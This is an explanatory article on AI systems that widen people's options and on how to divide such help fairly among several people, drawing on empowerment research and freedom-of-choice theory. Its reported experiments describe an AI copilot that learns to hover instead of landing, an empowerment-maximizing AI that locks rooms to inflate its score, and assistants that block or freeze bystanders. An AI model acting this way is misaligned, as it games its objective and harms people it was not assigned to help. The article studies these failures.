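# Distributing option expansion fairly when an AI serves many people at once

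## What it means for an AI to expand people's options

Option expansion is any action by an AI that increases the number, reliability or value of a person's options, where an option is an outcome the person could bring about if they chose to pursue it. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers in robotics and machine learning has built assistants that try to widen what a person can do and leave the choice to them, without trying to work out what they want. Nearly all of this work concerns an AI that helps one person. An AI that affects several people also needs a way to decide whose options to widen, by how much, and whose options may be reduced as a result, because the goal of widening options doesn't determine this.

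The definition concerns what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who lives next to a swimming pool and never swims still has the option of swimming. If a man uses a wheelchair and his library has steps at the door, a ramp adds an outcome to his option set, the list of outcomes open to him. If the lift inside fails every other day, repairing it makes the upper floor a more reliable option. Longer opening hours may add no new outcomes but still make an evening at the library worth more to him.

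*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines a possible goal as a statement about the world, or equivalently the set of states in which that statement is true. The AI then estimates how likely the person would be to reach that goal if they tried. This estimate relies on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and ignorance, so a side door that nobody knows about adds little to anyone's options. Telling people about the door can therefore be as important to expanding their options as building it.

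### Why not work out what people want?

The usual alternative to expanding people's options is for the AI to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and help them achieve it. A well-known formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine observes the person's behaviour, updates its estimate of the reward and acts on that estimate.

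Behaviour is often poor evidence of goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) points out that people pursue their goals imperfectly, sometimes do not know what those goals are, and change their minds. Even when someone pursues a goal perfectly, their behaviour may not reveal it. For example, someone walking down a hallway may want the kitchen or the garden behind it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls this aliasing, where different goals produce the same behaviour.

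*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses goals settles on B and opens it, which doesn't help. A robot that widens options opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person would not fit through, and D shut because D leads to the same place as C. The second robot is increasing the number of different places this particular person can reach, not just the number of open doors.

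Another argument for expanding people's options is that people with very different aims tend to want the same intermediate things, such as money, health and freedom of movement. Writers on AI risk call this pattern instrumental convergence and mostly worry about it, since acquiring resources might be useful to a machine with almost any goal. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) applies the same idea to helping others. If access to many future states serves most goals, an AI can help someone whose goals it doesn't know by providing that access. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes further and argues that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

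Expanding a person's options seems to protect against a wrong guess about their goal, but it is slower when the guess would have been good. Du and colleagues, who built assistants that work this way, simulated a person boxed in by four blocks and a helper who could move the blocks. When the helper weighed two possible goals and one of them was right, goal inference got the person there every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Widening options also succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Goal inference succeeded in only 55% of trials when neither candidate was the true goal, and in 50% when the helper treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the helper had put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person waited beside it, which gave the helper no new information.

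Some goals also involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to steer the family away from parenthood for that reason.

### Assistants built for one person

Most of these projects use some version of empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much a person's actions can influence future states. Du and colleagues tested a rough proxy for it with twenty people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a craft down between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's inputs but could not see the flags. One version of the copilot earned a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could still reach widely different positions. Players landed 33% of the time with that version and 17% of the time with a copilot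 that had no bonus. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, but when the researchers made the bonus too large, it learned to hover instead. Hovering kept every landing site open but prevented the player from landing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded a helper for increasing the number of future states another agent could reach. The helper had no information about what the other agent wanted, and whether it helped or obstructed depended on how far ahead the researchers let it look. In one small grid world, only the helper could work the switch for a door, and a helper that looked far enough ahead held the door open. In another, the other agent wanted an apple at the end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have few next moves inside the corridor.

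The calculation is harder in larger worlds. Myers and colleagues developed a way to learn it from experience and tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, teams with their helper averaged about 91 points, compared with 69 for teams with a helper that moved at random and 5 for teams with one that used the earlier method of Du's group. The human cooks in these runs were simulated.

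*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to language models with a coding assistant. The researchers assume that a programmer who types boilerplate is not deciding anything. They took solutions to 4,138 programming-contest problems, cut each one at a random point and had a language model estimate how probable the following text was. The assistant then learned to supply the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. It completes the obvious code and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make.

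Eighteen people tried the option-expanding assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the option-expanding assistant in practice (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative gain of 31%. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. By these figures, each person accepted slightly fewer suggestions from the option-expanding assistant on average, roughly 17 against 21.

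*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests, in its lay summary for the 2026 ICML conference, that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. That seems fair, since the study shows that programmers valued restraint, at least on contest-style problems. The study gives less direct evidence that anyone's options grew, because nobody measured what else the participants could have written. The better evidence for that comes from simulated programmers, who solved more than twice as many problems with one version of the assistant as with the strongest alternative.

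Each of these assistants helps one person. The lander has one pilot, and the code editor has one programmer. Even when Franzmeyer and colleagues put three helpers into a game of tag, the helpers protected a single player, and everyone else was an opponent. Myers and colleagues state that they assume a single human, and they call the choice of whom to empower a key consideration for anyone using such methods.

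### Three ways of serving many

An AI can come to affect many people in quite different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A robot fetching supplies for a nurse in a shared corridor can get in a patient's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish the user, the person the AI is assigned to help, from the bystander, someone the AI affects but isn't assigned to help. The nurse is the user, and the patient is a bystander who never agreed to have a robot in the corridor. The robot can leave bystanders with less influence over what happens to them, even though nobody intends it.

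Another case is an assistant in a group conversation, where everyone present is a user. OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* suggested using them to find a restaurant that suits everyone's tastes, or to settle a friendly debate with the AI as "impartial referee". Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported at the launch that most people preferred to talk to AI one-on-one. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* later announced that nobody could start or join a new group from July 9, 2026.

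Assistants designed for one person can end up involving others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such cases. In some, members of a household want different temperatures from the same smart-home assistant. In others, a person never uses the assistant, but it processes their name in somebody's email or their voice in the background.

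Current language models are awkward at serving several users at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to training. The standard format has a single slot for "the user", so messages from several people reach the model run together in one role. The researchers tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to keep a steady order of priority when users' aims conflicted. They had fixed the correct order beforehand, with a chief executive's instruction outranking an engineer's, but friends choosing a restaurant have no such ranking.

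The largest case is easy to overlook because each conversation has only one user. A single system talks separately with millions of people, whose lives affect one another outside those conversations. For example, two tenants may ask it for help getting the same flat. Each conversation may look like option expansion when considered alone, but only one tenant can move in, so each tenant is a user in one conversation and a bystander affected by the other. Researchers have barely begun to study this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how AI assistants can weaken people's control over their own lives. It finds that severe cases are a small share of use, but that the total volume of use still produces thousands of potentially disempowering interactions a day. It leaves the question of how users may disempower other users through AI to future work.

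### Options that people can share and options they cannot

How much people's interests conflict depends on the kind of option. Some options are copyable, meaning the AI can give them to one person without leaving less for anyone else. For example, if the AI explains to one driver how to appeal a parking fine, it can explain this just as well to the next, and all it uses up is the time the explanation takes.

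An option is rival if one person's use of it takes it away from others, as with a meeting room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. This can happen even if the assistant has no information that the team exists.

The value of a positional option, such as a qualification used to compete for jobs, depends on how a person ranks against others. If an AI helped every applicant earn the same certificate, those who already had it would keep it, but it would no longer set anyone apart, and the number of jobs would stay the same.

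The same help can fall under more than one of these headings. Advice on writing a job application is copyable as knowledge, but it is positional when someone uses it to get a particular job, and the job itself is rival. An AI that considers only the advice will conclude that it can help everyone without making anyone worse off.

### Ana and Ben

The distributive question already arises with two people. Ana can attain 2 outcomes and Ben can attain 8, meaning each can count on getting whichever outcome they choose from their own set. These two option sets make up their option profile, which is the list of each person's option set.

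An AI has time this afternoon to help either Ana or Ben. It could add an outcome to Ana's set, increasing it from 2 to 3, or to Ben's, increasing it from 8 to 9. Either action counts as option expansion, and every assistant described above would have known what to do if only one of them had been there. Whom should the AI help?

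## Measuring one person's options against another's

Ana and Ben would each gain one outcome, so their gains are equal by count. That one outcome would enlarge Ana's option set by half and Ben's by an eighth. In bits, a logarithmic unit in which each doubling of options counts as one, Ana's gain is more than three times Ben's. Any rule for dividing help between them needs a measure of what each person has and would gain, and the available measures give different results.

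### Counting

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) gave a much-discussed argument for it, proving that counting options is the only way to rank sets by freedom of choice that satisfies three axioms. The no-choice axiom treats any two single-option sets as equal, because neither offers a choice. The expansion axiom ranks a set of two options above a set containing just one of them. The independence axiom requires that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

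A commuter's options show why these axioms lead to counting. By the no-choice axiom, having only a train is equal to having only a car, so adding a bus to both makes train-and-bus equal to car-and-bus. Having only a bus is also equal to having only a bicycle, so adding a car to both makes car-and-bus equal to car-and-bicycle. Train-and-bus therefore equals car-and-bicycle, and the same steps work for any two pairs. By the expansion axiom, train-and-bus ranks above the train alone, so adding a car to both ranks three options above two. Repeating these steps ranks sets of every size by their number of options.

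Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If, in addition, the ranking of two sets has to stay the same when an option is added to both, but not when one is removed from both, there are also rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. All of these rankings depend only on the number of options, which Foster traces to the no-choice axiom. If the limit were five, a ninth option would add nothing to Ben's freedom, and Ana would be the only person the AI could help.

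Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive". It ignores how much options differ. Suppose a commuter who can take a red train gains the option of a blue train on the same line at the same time. Their count rises from one to two, exactly as it would if they had gained a car. The independence axiom is partly responsible. The red train alone ranks equal to the car alone, so the axiom requires them to stay equal when the blue train is added to both. Yet only the commuter with a car can still get to work when the line is closed. An AI that scored itself by counting could double its score for this commuter by adding a train that differs only in colour.

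One repair is to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, objects that this ignores degrees of difference. If someone already has a blue train, a red bus would add one group and so would a glass of red wine, although the wine is much less like a train than the bus is. Someone also has to decide which options are similar, and a person who photographs locomotives might put two trains in different groups.

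### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom. He imagined going home from the office under two rules. Under the first he may walk normally but may not hop on one leg, and under the second he may hop but may not walk. Counting options gives him the same freedom under both rules, which Sen thought absurd. He would also gain little if the first rule let him hop as well.

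Jones and Sugden proved that this objection is hard to accommodate while keeping the rest of the theory. Suppose that adding an option increases freedom if a reasonable person might like it best of everything in the set, and makes no difference otherwise. Adding hopping to walking then makes no difference, so walking alone offers as much freedom as the pair. Adding walking to hopping does increase freedom, so the pair offers more freedom than hopping alone. Walking alone must therefore offer more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the no-choice axiom.

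Economists more often value a set by its best option, as the person's own preferences rank it. That deals with hopping but gives no value to unchosen options. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On this view, a society in which she can only become a civil engineer is as good for her as one in which every profession is open. Foster also describes a middle course, which considers all the preferences Jill might turn out to have and ranks one set at least as high as another only if it is at least as good under every one of them. Variety is more useful to her when her preferences might vary more. This approach leaves many pairs of sets unranked, because some possible preferences favour one set and some the other.

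Foster extends this approach to a complete ranking, and the result depends on how many preferences are possible. The ranking goes by Jill's best option if she can have only one preference, but returns to counting options if she could have any preferences at all. This is awkward for an AI that expands options to avoid guessing what people want, because the less it assumes about their preferences, the closer it comes to counting options and the less able it is to answer Sen's objection.

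Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by their real freedom to achieve things they value and have reason to value. He calls these things functionings. Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* gives being literate and riding a bicycle as examples. A person's capability set contains the combinations of functionings, in effect the lives, that they could choose.

This definition requires freedom to be real, so permission to use a library's upper floor is worth little to someone who can't get up the stairs. It also requires the functionings to be ones people have reason to value, which excludes hopping home. Somebody therefore has to say what people have reason to value, and Silva-Leander writes that a methodological problem has so far prevented anyone from putting the approach fully into practice. Heitzig and Potham, who cite Sen as their inspiration, keep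 the requirement that freedom be real but drop the list of valuable things, partly because compiling one is so difficult.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity between actions and later states. In communications engineering, a channel's capacity is the most information a sender can get through it. Here the person's action is the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives. Empowerment is therefore how much someone who saw only the later state would learn, on average, about what the person did, if the person chose actions to make that amount as large as possible.

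Suppose a person has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door. Anyone who sees which door is open knows which button the person pressed, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, only three results are possible, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every button opens a random door, empowerment is zero however many buttons there are.

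Unreliable buttons fall in between. Suppose each of two buttons opens its own door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time. With perfect buttons, empowerment would be 1 bit. With these, a person who sees an open door is still slightly unsure which button opened it. This uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Subtracting it from 1 bit leaves about 0.53 bits, so a 10% failure rate reduces the person's empowerment by nearly half.

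This deals with duplicates that lead to exactly the same state. The two trains still count as separate options if the AI's model of the world records their colour, because arriving on a red train is then a different state from arriving on a blue one. The calculation also leaves out the person's goals, so the four doors are worth 2 bits whether they lead to four places the person might want to go or to four empty cupboards.

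### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham base their measure, individual power, on goals. For each possible goal, they first calculate a goal-attainment capability, C, recursively. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the situation has ended without it. Otherwise, C is the average of its values in the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana wants a book from the upper floor of the library. The bus to the library always runs, but the lift works only 80% of the time, and without it she has to give up. With γ = 0.9, her capability when she reaches the lift is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At the bus stop, one step earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. C is therefore the probability that she would attain the goal if she tried, discounted for the time it would take. The averages depend on predictions of what Ana, the AI and everyone else would do in the meantime.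 Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from axioms, but the axioms allow more than one formula, and they describe their choice of the simplest as pragmatic.

Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the person's possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that controls how much reliability matters. When a person is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose, every C is 1 and the formula reduces to log₂ k. Ana's two certain outcomes give her 1 bit, and Ben's eight give him 3 bits.

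The formula follows from seven fairly intuitive axioms. Four of them make individual power a sum with one term per goal: power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are; it rises when any goal becomes more attainable; a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare; and a goal nobody could reach adds nothing. A reliability axiom makes the total rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A delay axiom says that slowing everything down equally never changes a ranking, which then forces each term to be C raised to some exponent.

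The logarithm comes from Heitzig and Potham's last axiom, which requires the power from independent choices in separate parts of life to add up. A person who can choose between two breakfasts and, independently, among four routes to work has eight possible mornings. Measured in bits, the breakfasts contribute 1 and the routes 2, which add up to the 3 bits for eight mornings.

ζ exceeds 1 because of the reliability axiom. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The tosses have four possible outcomes in all, each with a probability of one half if the person picks the right coin. If ζ were 1, the sum inside the logarithm would be 2 in both cases. With ζ = 2, it is 2 for the certain outcomes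 and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the coin tosses, so the first person has 1 bit and the second has none.

The value of ζ can determine which of two people counts as less powerful. If Ben could achieve each of his eight outcomes only half the time he tried, while Ana's two remained certain, he would have 2 bits to Ana's 1 with ζ = 1. With ζ = 2 they would have 1 bit each, and with ζ = 3 Ben would have 0 bits. An AI that gives priority to the less powerful person would therefore help Ana when ζ = 1 and Ben when ζ = 3.

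Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose the only goals on the list are eight possible outcomes. A person who fully controls which one occurs has 3 bits. If chance picks one with equal probability whatever the person does, ζ = 2 gives them −3 bits. It's hard to see why this symmetry should settle whether Ana or Ben has the stronger claim to help, though it is a neat way to fix the scale.

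Sen's problem also applies to this measure. Individual power ignores which goals a person can attain, so someone who is certain to attain one goal and can attain no other has 0 bits whether that goal is walking home or hopping home, which is a version of the no-choice axiom.

### Menus that are too long

Counting and empowerment both favour longer menus. Individual power doesn't always, because it allows for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model a person who wants one item from a menu of k and picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). The number β measures how accurately the person chooses. As the menu grows, the wrong items together attract more of the choices. Power is greatest when

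k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, a person has the most power with a menu of about 19 items. With five items, they find the one they want 83% of the time and have 1.8 bits of power. With 19, they find it only 53% of the time but have 2.4 bits, because there are many more things they might get. With 100, their success rate drops to 17% and their power to 1.5 bits.

For a less accurate chooser with β = 1, the best menu has only two items. So two people can have very unequal power even when their menus are identical. If the AI showed both people the same 19 items, the more accurate chooser would have 2.4 bits of power and the less accurate one about −1.6, which is worse than if someone had fixed the outcome for that person in advance.

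How an AI should respond to this depends on where β comes from. Heitzig and Potham suggest that β may vary with the situation, which would give the AI a reason to make choices easier, for instance by labelling the items better, as well as to shorten menus. But somebody has to estimate β. If the AI underestimates how well a person chooses, it will withhold options they could have used, even though it aims to empower them. The formula describes a model of choice, and Heitzig and Potham offer no experiment on how real people cope with long menus.

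### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power and empowerment are related. They connect the two through goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the person actually uses ≤ empowerment

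Suppose a person usually attains whatever they try for, and no course of events satisfies two of their possible goals at once. An observer can then guess the goal by checking which one came true. The more individual power the person has, the more often this guess must be right, and Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits that events reveal about the goal. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so the actions must convey at least that many bits. Empowerment is the most that any way of acting could convey, so it can't be below this minimum.

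High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. The reverse isn't true, and the researchers give an example in which an AI that maximizes empowerment leaves a person unable to reach any of their possible goals. The person has three time steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. The AI can either unlock the rooms or lock them and switch on a board of seven toggles unrelated to any of the four goals. With the board, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step (flip one of the toggles or wait), which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three times or stay out altogether, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore locks the rooms and switches on the board.

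The other failure is that goal revelation can stay the same when a person stops getting what they want. A person has two possible goals and a device that delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that trying for either goal produces the other, the person never gets what they wanted. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who has the wiring diagram can infer just as much about the person's goal. Individual power does fall after the swap, because it depends on whether people attain the goal they are pursuing.

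Both examples are deliberately extreme, so the researchers also tested more ordinary conditions. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by each measure. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor, which ranks states in the same order as individual power, agreed in 41.8%. The researchers' comparison of this to a coin flip understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The reported correlation between empowerment and the floor implies that they put about 79% of all pairs of states in the same order.

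If each state were a different person's situation, the two measures would give different answers about who was worse off in roughly one comparison out of five. These environments also made agreement more likely, since every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires. Real surroundings contain many things that people could change but don't want to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Empowerment is therefore probably a worse guide to who needs help in a real building than in these simulations.

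### Counts or bits?

Even when two people's options are all certain and all distinct, their gains can look very different in counts and in bits.

| Change in option set | Options gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ben, from 8 to 9 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Ana, from 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, from 8 to 12 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Ben, from 8 to 16 | 8 | 1 |

Doubling either person's options adds one bit, although Ana gains two options and Ben gains eight. If the AI had to choose between giving Ana one more option and giving Ben four more, helping Ben would produce the higher total count, but the total in bits would be the same either way. Using bits instead of counts therefore favours people with few options, even before anyone has chosen a rule for combining scores across people. This is easy to miss because the logarithm looks like a technical detail.

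Heitzig and Potham use the logarithm for the usual reason, which is to make the scores for one person's unconnected choices add up. That reason has little to do with fairness, and it doesn't imply that a third option does more for Ana than a ninth does for Ben. In their 2025 version, they called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because combining scores across people would transform the numbers again anyway.

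A better argument for bits is that they are less sensitive to how finely someone describes the options. Suppose the AI's designers decide to record the time of day at which each outcome happens, and each of Ana's and Ben's outcomes can happen at four different times. Ana's 2 options become 8, and her possible gain of 1 becomes 4. In bits, both people's totals rise by 2, but Ana's possible gain is still log₂(12/8), or 0.58. Gains in bits are unaffected by a change of description as long as it multiplies everybody's options by the same number.

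Descriptions are often more detailed for some people than for others. If the designers split only Ana's two outcomes into four variants each, she now has 3 bits, the same as Ben, though her life hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead of using a separate list of goals. That removes one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to decide how much detail the AI's model of the world contains. If the model has a lot of detail about Ben's neighbourhood and little about Ana's, the AI will find more options for Ben.

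### Does a shared scale make people comparable?

Comparing people's satisfaction is difficult because there is no obvious common unit. It also raises the problem of utility monsters, hypothetical people who would get so much more satisfaction than anyone else that maximizing the total would mean giving them everything. Heitzig and Potham argue that their measure avoids these problems because C always lies between 0 and 1. In the 2025 version, they make capability comparable across people by treating goals as events that either happen or don't, so a 70% chance of catching the last train counts the same for everyone.

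The scale makes the attainment of any single goal comparable between people. It also limits the score for each goal, so no one can claim that a single goal counts a thousand times over. But it doesn't limit the number of goals, so a person with enormously many attainable goals can still have an enormous total, even if the logarithm slows its growth.

Individual power also doesn't measure how much a goal matters to the person who might pursue it, so the option of singing in a choir adds as much to the score of someone who hates singing as to the score of someone who loves it. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) sets out a general framework for comparing well-being that accounts for both a person's circumstances and their preferences. Under this framework, two people in the same circumstances can have different levels of well-being.

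Defenders of individual power can fairly reply that this is deliberate. Once preferences count, the AI must again infer people's goals from their behaviour. People could also get more help by exaggerating how much they care. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise, in which the AI weights each goal by its current estimate of how likely the person is to hold it. The score would then reflect the choir's value to the singer. But it would also give little weight to options that the AI doesn't expect a person to want, which is a serious drawback if they have just changed their mind.

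Without such weights, a person's power measured on a shared scale can stay the same while their life gets much worse. Suppose Ana's two outcomes are seeing a doctor this week and visiting her sister, and Ben's eight are tables at eight different restaurants. If Ana lost the doctor's appointment and gained a table at one of Ben's restaurants, she would still have two certain outcomes, so her power would still be exactly 1 bit.

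## How helping one person can shrink another's options

Once two people's options have scores, researchers can check whether an AI that raises one score lowers the other. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues did this with simulated people in small grid worlds in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the study that used the example of a nurse, a patient and a robot in a shared corridor. They found that an assistant can reduce a bystander's options while doing just what its designers trained it to do for the user. They first posted the work in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers* and later added a theorem and many more test worlds.

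### How the loss builds up

Bystander disempowerment is a fall in a bystander's empowerment compared with what it would have been under a reference policy for the AI. A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation. If J_B(π) is the empowerment a bystander can expect over an episode while the AI follows policy π, then an AI with policy π_A disempowers the bystander when

J_B(π_A) < J_B(π_ref)

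If a patient could expect 2 bits with the reference robot and has 1.2 with the actual one, the actual robot reduces the patient's options by 0.8 bits. The formula does not include the patient's goals or the robot's intentions.

The researchers trace such losses to local trade-off actions, which increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. They prove that disempowerment arises when an assistant systematically chooses these actions. An occasional trade-off may not disempower the bystander, because other actions can make up for it.

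An action's effect on the patient here means the difference it would make if the robot took that action once and then returned to the reference policy. On average, these effects add up to exactly the total gain or loss. As an invented example, suppose the robot makes ten choices during an episode. Four are local trade-offs that each take 0.5 bits from the patient, three happen to clear the patient's way and add 0.2 bits each, and the rest make no difference. The total is −2 + 0.6 = −1.4 bits, so the robot disempowers the patient. With only one trade-off, the total would be −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 bits, and the patient would be slightly better off than under the reference policy.

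An assistant that maximizes only the user's score won't try to avoid trade-offs between the user and other people. Suppose a box shuts the user into a corner beside a hallway. Pushing the box into the hallway gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from a bystander. Pulling it the other way gives the user 1.9 bits and takes none from the bystander. The assistant pushes the box because the user gains 0.1 bits more that way, even though the bystander loses 1 bit.

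The researchers saw an even worse outcome in one of their own grids, where the user gained nothing from the bystander's loss. Their assistant pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in, although it would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone.

### Disempower-Grid

The Disempower-Grid test worlds are 5×5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. Each person walks towards a goal, and neither gains or loses anything when the other arrives, so any conflict between them comes from the space they share.

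The assistant has one of four levels of capability. At the first level, it has a body and can only push boxes that are next to it. At the second, it can also pull boxes, which lets it undo its own moves. At the third, it has no body and can move any box on the grid. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each level and tested two objectives. Under the first, the assistant tried to maximize the user's empowerment without any information about goals. Under the second, it could see the user's goal and tried to maximize their chance of reaching it.

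To estimate a person's empowerment, the program has them take each possible first step, lets everyone move at random for a while, and records where the person ends up. Their score is the number of bits of information the final square provides about the first step. Someone boxed into a single square scores 0 bits, because every first step leads to the same place. The estimate treats all first steps as equally likely instead of searching for the most informative mix, so it can be slightly too low. For the person with four buttons, two of which open the same door, it would give 1.5 bits instead of 1.58.

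The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its capability and objective. This still happened when the assistant knew the user's goal, so the problem is not just a flaw in empowerment as an objective. An assistant that pursues one person's goal can also push a box into someone else's way.

More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the first version of the study suggests why. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much. It had fewer ways to help and no way to reverse a bad push. Extra abilities do give an assistant new ways to harm a bystander. For example, an assistant with a body can block a hallway by standing in it, while one without a body can't. But some abilities also give the assistant ways to avoid harm, which it may or may not use.

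The simplest way assistants reduced bystanders' options was by blocking a passage with a box. They also created new bottlenecks by rearranging boxes in open space, and sometimes failed to free a trapped bystander. The assistant that could freeze people learned to do so, and did it more as training went on, though nobody had rewarded it for this. The user's empowerment tended to be higher when the bystander was frozen, probably because a frozen bystander can't get in the way.

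We can't infer from these results how often assistants would disempower bystanders in real buildings. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits, places boxes around them, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest route. The user therefore has a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues also say that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Many buildings have those, but an office with wide corridors might produce much lower rates.

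The simulated people also follow fixed rules. In the newer experiments, they plan a short route to their goal, but they never agree to take turns or ask the assistant to move a box. A real bystander could complain after the first blocked corridor, which might prevent the next one. They might also stop using the corridor, so a short obstruction would have a lasting effect that these experiments can't capture.

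### Compared with which assistant?

Whether an assistant has disempowered anyone depends on the reference policy it is compared with. The first version of the study labelled a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and last five rounds of training. An assistant acts roughly at random at the start of training, so this is close to using a random assistant as the reference. Two other obvious choices are no assistant and an impartial assistant, here one that maximizes the total of both people's empowerment.

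These can lead to different judgements of the same behaviour. In the following invented cases, a bystander who can walk anywhere has 2 bits and a trapped one has 0.

| What the assistant does | Bystander's bits | Random reference | Absent reference | Impartial reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often waits at the mouth of a hallway | 1.7 | 1.5: no loss | 2: loss of 0.3 | 2: loss of 0.3 |
| Ignores a bystander who is already trapped | 0 | 0.5: loss of 0.5 | 0: no loss | 2: loss of 2 |
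| Frees the user in the only way possible, which narrows the bystander's route | 1 | 1.5: loss of 0.5 | 2: loss of 1 | 1: no loss |

Compared with a random assistant, one that waits in the hallway looks harmless, because the random assistant would have got in the way even more. The same comparison makes ignoring the trapped bystander look harmful, because random moves would sometimes have freed them by accident. A random assistant is convenient for an experiment because it is easy to run and favors neither person. But it is hard to see why a patient's claim against a hospital robot should depend on what the robot would have done by moving at random.

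A more natural test of what the assistant has taken away is to compare people's options with those they would have if it were absent. Research on side effects, the unintended changes a machine makes while doing a task, has found several complications with this test. For instance, an absent robot differs from an idle one, because a robot standing still can block a narrow hallway.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A similar problem arises with an AI that already runs a building's lifts. If the reference is what would happen if the AI stopped working, everyone upstairs starts with very few options, so even a very unfair lift service would count as disempowering nobody.

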